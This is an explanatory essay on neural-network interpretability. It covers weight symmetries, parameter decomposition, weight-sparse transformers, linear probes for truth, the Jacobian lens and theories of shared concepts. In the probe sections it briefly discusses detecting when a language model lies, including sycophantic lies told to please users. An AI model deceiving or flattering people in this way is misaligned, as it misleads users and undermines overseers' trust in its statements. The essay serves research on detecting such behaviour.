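Take a single neuron with two inputs. Its incoming weights are 3 and 1, its bias (a constant that it adds to the total) is −2, and its outgoing weight is 4. If both inputs are 1, the total is 2, and the neuron contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the next layer. Now double the incoming weights and the bias, and halve the outgoing weight. The total becomes 4, and the contribution is 4 × 2 = 8 again. The two versions agree on every input, because doubling a number before a ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. Any positive factor would do, so the neuron has infinitely many equivalent settings.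 (This doesn't work for GELU, a smoother function that many language models use instead of ReLU, but the next two rewritings do.)

Two neurons in the same layer can also swap places without changing the network's output, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. The number of possible orderings for a layer of 3,072 neurons has more than 9,000 digits.

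The third rewriting applies to the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. We can treat the list as a point in a space, rotate the space, and adjust every matrix that writes to the list or reads from it so that each layer receives the same information as before. Most transformers also rescale the list before each layer reads it, but this needn't interfere if we first merge any fixed scaling of individual numbers into the next matrix. The remaining rescaling depends on the point's distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves.

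So "this weight is 3" describes one way of writing the network down, not what the network computes. A city's longitude similarly depends on where we put the zero meridian, but the distance between two cities doesn't. In the example, the product of the first incoming weight and the outgoing weight is 12 in both versions, and the same inputs make the neuron active. A well-defined unit of the computation must also stay the same under every such rewriting. Equivalent versions can still differ in how they learn. For example, if a rewriting doubles a neuron's activation, the simplest training method would adjust its outgoing weight by twice as much.

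### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component must be simple, and the network must need only a few of them on any one input. Without these two requirements, the whole network could count as a single component.

The matrix that compresses the three features at 120 degrees in a plane into two numbers has a natural decomposition into three components. Its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), so each column is the direction of one feature. Each component keeps one column and sets the other two to zero, and the three components add up to the matrix. If only the first feature is present, the other two components multiply zeros, so removing them doesn't change the two numbers. When the same weights read the features back, those two components contribute only negative read-outs, which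 the ReLU removes. Standard factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, would give at most two parts here, because the matrix has only two rows.

A set of components that meets these requirements still meets them after we rescale a neuron, swap two neurons or rotate the internal space, if we rewrite every component the same way. The rewritten components still add up to the rewritten weights, the network needs the same ones on each input, and they are no more complicated than before. But this doesn't guarantee that only one set of components meets the requirements.

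Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, which trains the components with three losses:

1. Faithfulness is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. Minimality is the difference between the original output and the output from only the k most important components, where the method estimates importance from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each component).
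3. Simplicity penalises components that span many layers or whose matrices have high rank. A matrix of rank one reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction.

In practice, the simplicity loss adds up powers of the matrices' singular values, which measure how much each matrix stretches its inputs. Rotations don't change these values, but rescaling a neuron does, so the method treats some equivalent networks differently.

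Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose correct components they thought they knew. When a network compressed 5 features into 2 numbers, or 40 into 10, the components pointed almost exactly along the right columns, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were about 11 and 7 per cent too short. Another network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 separate functions, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found components for the individual functions, even when the neurons were in two layers and each component had to span both. But some components also computed part of a second function, more often in the two-layer network.

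Braun and colleagues describe the single-column matrices, which served as the "known" answers, only as reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms, so the tests show that the method finds the components its designers had in mind. The method was also sensitive to the choice of k. Every component took up as much memory as the entire network, so dividing 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require 280 billion numbers.

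### Random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single matrix. For a 768-by-3,072 weight matrix, a subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

The new method also drops k. A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent therefore stays as it is when g is 1, while any fraction of it may be removed when g is 0. Two losses penalise changes in the network's output, one with random multipliers in every layer at once and the other in one layer at a time. A third penalises high values of g, and the faithfulness loss is unchanged.

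Removing parts by random amounts is a stricter test of whether they are unimportant than removing them all together. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both could pass as unimportant if they were always removed together. Removing them by different amounts changes the output, which shows that the network uses them.

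The method avoided the shrinkage and recovered the expected components in all the earlier toy models, as well as in two harder ones that the first method couldn't handle. But it splits a mechanism that spans several layers into several subcomponents, which somebody then has to group. This was easy in the toy models because the researchers already knew the groups.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

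Random sampling will rarely find the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the combinations that change the output most, and trained the subcomponents so that even these removals would have little effect. They also added a penalty on subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert words to activations and back.

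The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. When only the important ones were kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12 per cent of its training. The subcomponents therefore capture a lot of what the model does but leave out much of what it learned later.

The decomposition also divides the network differently from the way researchers usually do. In the second layer, each subcomponent that controls attention spanned more than one attention head. One pair made several heads attend to recent words, and removing one member of the pair greatly reduced that attention. This is a single mechanism in the decomposition but would appear as several in a list of heads.

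Bushnaq and colleagues tested another subcomponent by editing it. It was important at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with smaller side effects. They say they picked a favourable case, so the experiment is better evidence about this subcomponent than about how useful the method is for editing.

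The decomposition holds up much less well when someone searches hard for exceptions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved when they removed supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the worst combination they could find. A 20-step search produced a divergence of 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions), but a 320-step search produced 40, a complete breakdown. They argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that people might realistically make. That is sensible for editing a model, but it means that whether a part counts as "unused" depends partly on what we plan to do with the network.

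### Do the same components come back?

The decomposition does well on one version of the uniqueness test. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), whereas the number of latents that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. If the decomposition split a general subcomponent into many specialized ones, random removal would leave some of them active on the wrong inputs and spoil the output.

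A decomposition can produce a stable number of subcomponents without producing the same ones each time. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.81 for the latents of ordinary transcoders.

Part of this gap arises because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of two similarities, one between the directions they read from and one between the directions they write to. Two subcomponents that agree at 0.7 in both respects score only 0.49. Taken separately, the reading and writing directions had average similarities of 0.52 and 0.48. These are still well below 0.81, but slightly above the 0.44 for transcoders trained, like the subcomponents, to preserve the model's final output. Ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce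 each layer's activations, including details that don't affect the output, and this seems to make their latents more repeatable.

The average could hide a stable core like the one in SAEs. Even so, it's hard to claim that the method has found the model's one true set of parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't. They suggest that there may be a range of equally good decompositions, and that matching the network's computation matters more than agreement between seeds. Their view is reasonable if every decomposition in the range predicts the same effects of editing the network. If the predictions differ, at least some are wrong about how the network works.

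A narrower decomposition may be more repeatable. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the components that a network uses on chosen inputs, and put everything else into one large component. They report reproducible circuits in small language models. Like the circuits in the previous section, these units are relative to a task.

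### Networks with very few connections

Researchers can force a network to have simple parts as it trains, instead of looking for them in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

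Sparsity also removes most of the freedom to rotate the internal space. A rotation would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero, so sparsity favours particular axes. Neurons can still swap places, but a single number in the list passed between layers can now be a meaningful unit, and so can a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models have their own explanations, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

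Gao and colleagues compared circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

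The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The components involved have 41 connections in total, so most of these do something else.

Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the text so far. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Ten tokens into the text, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But 40 tokens into the nested list, the average is only 0.05, so we would expect the network to wrongly close it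 with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also make it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current hardware and software process scattered connections inefficiently. At a fixed size, sparser models also make worse predictions. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

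### Found or built in?

These circuits may also exist in ordinary networks in a more tangled form, or they may exist only because the training left so few connections. Biology has examples of both. The hereditary elements that Mendel inferred from specially bred peas also exist in wild plants, while mesosomes, the membrane folds seen in bacteria under electron microscopes, were an artefact of how the cells were prepared.

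If superposition makes an ordinary network a compressed version of a larger, sparser one, then sparse training might reveal what the ordinary network is compressing. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and ordinary models share circuit patterns. Their best evidence is that similarly capable ordinary models also fail on long nested lists. They predicted this specific, unexpected mistake from the sparse circuit, which they found without using those models. This supports a shared algorithm, in which a network estimates nesting depth by averaging over the text. But it doesn't show that ordinary networks store the average in one place, because a network that spread it over hundreds of neurons would make the same mistake.

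Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

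This shows that the ordinary model uses information about quotation marks in the direction the bridge picked out. It is weaker evidence that the direction was already a separate unit, because training rewarded the sparse model for matching the ordinary one. Each bridge also works like an SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so another training run might have divided the same information differently.

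Researchers could help settle this by training several sparse models from different random starts and bridging each of them to the same ordinary network. If the same units kept appearing, but did not appear when the ordinary network had random weights, they would probably belong to the ordinary network. If each sparse model produced different units and all of them worked equally well, the division into units would come from the sparse training.

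A more independent check would be to apply parameter decomposition to the ordinary network without using the sparse one. The two methods have different biases, since sparse training limits the number of connections and parameter decomposition limits the number of components in use on each input. If both found a part that reads the type of quotation mark and passes it on, that would be good evidence that neither method had created the part. If the decomposition found no such part but still predicted the effects of removing weights, the pair of quotation-mark neurons would look more like a solution that the sparse network needed because it had so few connections.

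## Concepts and whether networks share them

The function of the pair of quotation-mark neurons is easy to describe because closing a string is a narrow task. But people who want to check an AI system usually ask about much broader concepts. To find out whether a language model is lying, for example, it would help to know whether the model represents a statement as true, and whether "true" corresponds to anything definite inside the model.

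This could mean three things. The information might be present, so that someone with the activations could work out whether the model's input was a true statement. The model might use the information, so that changing it would change the model's output. And a single unit might carry it, instead of a separate unit for each topic or kind of sentence. Presence is the easiest to show, and it doesn't imply the others. In the earlier example of a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, one neuron recorded gender, but the rest of the model didn't use it.

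### Looking for truth with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. To train one for truth, researchers write statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", run the model on each, and record its activation x at the end of the statement. The probe calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true, w is a direction in the space of activations and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researchers then try the probe on statements it wasn't trained on.

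In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a more flexible kind of probe on several topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. Depending on the model, it sorted between 71 and 83 per cent of the statements correctly. A year earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes without telling them which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, one for each possible answer, and looked for a direction that gave the two opposite verdicts. If the probe gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, the loss is

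(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. But properties other than truth can also make this loss small. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each example, and the method often learned to detect the word. A probe that accepts the "yes" statement after one word and the "no" statement after the other has a loss of zero.

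In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether LLaMA models use the information about truth in their activations. Adding a truth direction to the activations as the models processed false statements made them more likely to label those statements true. Subtracting it as they processed true statements made them more likely to label those statements false.

Negation caused more trouble. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements often did little better than guessing when tested on negated ones. Four statements show how this can happen.

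| Statement | True? | Do the two places belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

A probe trained on only the first two statements could rely on either property, because the two always agree there. If it relies on whether the places belong together, it will get both negated statements wrong. If it relies equally on both properties, they will cancel out on the negated statements and the probe will do no better than chance. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions in several models, one that tracked truth and one whose relation to truth reversed with negation. By training on both affirmative and negated statements, they could separate the two directions and classify about 94 per cent of simple statements correctly.

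Later results are mixed. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported that more capable models had more consistent truth directions, particularly under negation, and that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and in question answering. Waïss Azizian and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a question correctly. They found that the directions for different tasks had little in common and that probes for one task failed on others. Patrick Haller and colleagues varied the form of the statements instead of their subject, and found that probes became less reliable as the wording grew less like the models' training text.

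Some of this disagreement may arise because the probes measured different things. Whether a sentence about Paris is true doesn't depend on the model, but a model's representation of whether its own answers are correct might depend partly on its confidence. In 2026 Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues proposed that models have both general and specific truth directions. Their probes transferred well between most kinds of truth they tested, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each, so a general direction was available, but the specific directions were better for changing the model's behaviour.

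So information about truth in general seems to be present as a single unit, while the model relies more on several narrower ones. "Truth" may also be the wrong name for the general direction. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what determines a representation's content, for instance the inputs that produce it or the behaviour it leads to. Most true statements in these datasets are also things a well-informed person would say, so a probe could be detecting either property. Only cases where the two differ, such as popular misconceptions, can show which.

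### Concepts that a model can put into words

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started instead from the words a model can produce. They studied several of Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text.

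To find these directions, they measured how a tiny change to an activation h in one layer would alter the final layer's activations at the same position and every later one. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The Jacobian lens combines J with the numbers the model uses to turn its final activations into words, which gives one direction per word. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, not only ones that affect the next word in a particular text. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

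When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

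This shows that the directions affect the answer, but other directions carrying the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged activations to get a representation of each concept without the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They compared the two parts in two tests. In one, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

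| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five words | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the concept's representation in the first test, and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. So most of the representation has little effect on whether the model can name the concept or reason with it in these tasks. A probe trained to detect the concept could rely on the rest of the representation and still be very accurate.

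A model can also use the same information through the J-space for one task and by a different route for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked what language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so its choice of which language to write in doesn't depend on the unit it uses to name the language.

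They found the same split with the number of characters in a line. When they exchanged numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the model's answer to a question about the count changed from 46 to 65, but the model still started new lines in the same place. In the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, moving the activation along the curve for the count did change the line breaks. "The model's concept of line length" could therefore refer to what changes the reported count or to what changes the line breaks, much as "gene" can refer to a difference that predicts a trait or a sequence that codes for a product.

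Some of the match with human concepts is built into the method, because the lens's designers defined one direction for each vocabulary entry. The empirical finding is how much of the model's reasoning depends on those directions. But when the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked several questions about it, the new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts only weakly present in the lens, especially numbers. The model might handle those concepts outside the J-space, or its directions for them might not correspond to single words.

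The J-space also leaves the number of concepts unclear. There are more word directions than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways, and the limit of 25 is partly arbitrary. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that several active words may be facets of a single object or scene. They cite an analysis that found only about six coherent ideas at a time. Neel Nanda's contribution to the same collection includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those results don't depend entirely on Anthropic's systems.

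Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information becomes available for conscious thought and speech in people. The other commentators question how far the comparison goes, because nobody has shown that the model has separate specialised modules for a workspace to connect. The experiments on word directions don't depend on the comparison, but they leave open which tasks use the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues can't predict this for an arbitrary task. A harmful habit that had become automatic in the model might not use the J-space at all.

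### A concept is not yet a belief

A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model combines them. If the lens shows that "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. These are propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false, or that someone could try to bring about. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their readouts, which can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

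Chalmers argues that to predict what a system will do, we need to know its propositional attitudes as well as the propositions it represents. A system that represents a war breaking out might believe that it has happened, want it to happen, or only be supposing it to work out the consequences. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

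A truth probe gets closer to this than a list of words, since it classifies a whole statement as true or false. But it would still have to distinguish what the model believes from what it represents as true in a story it is reading. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from those that are only available, like your belief that Paris is the capital of France when you are asleep. He suggests that in a network, the active ones would be in the activations and the rest in the weights. A method that reads only activations would therefore miss most of what a model believes at any moment.

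Chalmers doesn't assume that a network has a mind, or that ordinary words like "belief" will turn out to be the right ones. He counts even a thermostat as representing the current temperature and having a goal temperature. He also takes seriously the Churchlands' complaint that belief and desire are crude categories. But while they predicted that everyday psychology would be eliminated, he expects researchers to correct it by refining those categories.

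### Why networks might share concepts

The universality hypothesis, which the work on clocks and pizzas tested for circuits, also covers features. When Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020, they had what they described as anecdotal evidence that image classifiers trained on photographs of places shared some simple visual features with classifiers trained on photographs of objects. Simple features are also the easiest case for the hypothesis, because edges and curves efficiently describe almost any photograph.

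Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both depend on what dogs are like, so an image model and a language model could both improve by representing what dogs are like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists such shared representations among five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging, and compares them to the universality of phase transitions in physics.

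John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to prove when different observers must arrive at the same concept. They start with some data divided into parts, and a latent, which in statistics means a variable that isn't observed directly (and not an entry in an SAE's dictionary). They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: given the latent, the parts are independent of one another.
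2. Redundancy: the latent can be recovered from any one of the parts.

If a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with both equally likely, the chance of heads on the first flip is 50 per cent. After one head, the chance rises to 68 per cent because that flip is evidence about the coin's bias. The flips therefore aren't independent. But if we know that the bias is 80 per cent, the chance of heads stays at 80 per cent whatever the earlier flips were, so the bias satisfies mediation.

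The bias doesn't satisfy redundancy if each part is a single flip, since guessing the bias from one flip is wrong one time in five. But if each part is a batch of 25 flips, the majority in a batch gives the wrong answer only about once in 2,700 tries, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent. Other candidates fail one of the conditions. A complete record of all the flips satisfies mediation, but nobody could recover it from one batch. A constant is easy to recover from any batch, but knowing it doesn't make the batches independent.

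Suppose Ann and Bob make the same predictions about the flips but use different latents. Ann's satisfies mediation, so given its value, any two batches are independent. Bob's satisfies redundancy, so he can calculate it from either batch and get the same value. Given the value of Ann's latent, Bob's two calculations are therefore independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Anyone who knows Ann's latent can therefore work out Bob's. If both latents satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and they are the same variable under different names. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of this result for conditions that hold only approximately.

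### The dispute over the gas

Wentworth's main physical example is a gas in a box. He argues that its energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything that any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, could use to predict its motion more than a short time ahead.

The gas comes close to meeting the two conditions. We can estimate the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees from the average energy of the 25 million molecules in any cubic micrometre of room air. Once we know the temperature and density, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one. Very small regions are not enough to estimate the temperature well, just as single flips are not enough in the coin example. In a cube ten nanometres on a side, the estimate would typically be off by about 50 degrees.

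Sceptics reply that somebody still has to choose the parts, the scale and the variables, because the microstate doesn't determine how to coarse-grain it, as we saw with entropy. Wentworth's short list would also be incomplete for Jaynes's two kinds of argon, since a chemist who can separate them needs to know how much there is of each. And descriptions at different scales may not fit together into one set of concepts. For example, where light rays cross to form a bright edge, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while the wave theory predicts a pattern of fringes that ray optics can't describe.

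Another objection is that networks may converge because people made all their training data. Photographers choose what to photograph, cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and writers describe what interests other people. An image model and a language model could represent dogs similarly because both learned from data that reflects how people divide up the world. Adding satellite pictures and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

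The best reply is that the objections apply to the natural abstraction hypothesis and not to the theorem. The hypothesis is the further claim that natural latents are common and that capable learners will find them. The theorem assumes that the observers agree about the data, how to divide it into parts and what to predict. The two chemists don't agree about the data, because only one of them can tell the argons apart, so their case doesn't contradict the theorem.

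That claim is well supported for the gas. Each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by more than 100, so after ten collisions, or about 1.5 nanoseconds, the error has grown by a factor of at least 10²⁰. An observer with far better instruments than ours could follow the molecules for only slightly longer. Energy and particle number survive because collisions conserve them. The choice of scale matters less than the sceptics suggest, because a cubic micrometre and a cubic centimetre of air give the same temperature. But this argument depends on chaos and conservation laws, and nobody has a comparable one for truth or for most of the other concepts that people would like to find in a language model.

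The convergence is still useful if shared human data explains it. A model trained on human writing will probably have many human concepts, and methods developed on one such model may work on another. But there would be no guarantee of this for a model trained in some other way.

### Measuring the similarity

Huh and colleagues compared image and language models by giving them pictures and the matching captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly, and counted how many of those pictures' captions were also among the ten closest to the original picture's caption in the language model. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours. More capable language models scored higher, but the best scores were only about 16 per cent. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicated strong agreement with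 a lot of noise or mostly different representations.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks tend to score higher on common similarity measures for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

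Scores can also be too low. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that two networks with identical features can look different if their neurons combine those features differently. If one network has a neuron for each feature and a neuron in the other mixes three features equally, the mixed neuron's correlation with its best match in the first network is only 1/√3, about 0.58.

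Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different random starts to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even counting only the features both networks had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. When they trained an SAE on each network and compared latents instead of neurons, the score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and by more than it did with an untrained SAE. It fell for those with 8, perhaps because they had fewer features in common. Image classifiers trained from different random starts also looked more alike in their deeper layers when compared by their latents.

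A low score between neurons is therefore poor evidence that two networks have different concepts. But the networks in each pair learned from the same data, so their agreement can't show whether the shared features come from the world or from the people who collected the examples. Comparing the latents of networks with very different training data would be more informative, such as one trained on photographs and another on the echoes bats use to navigate.
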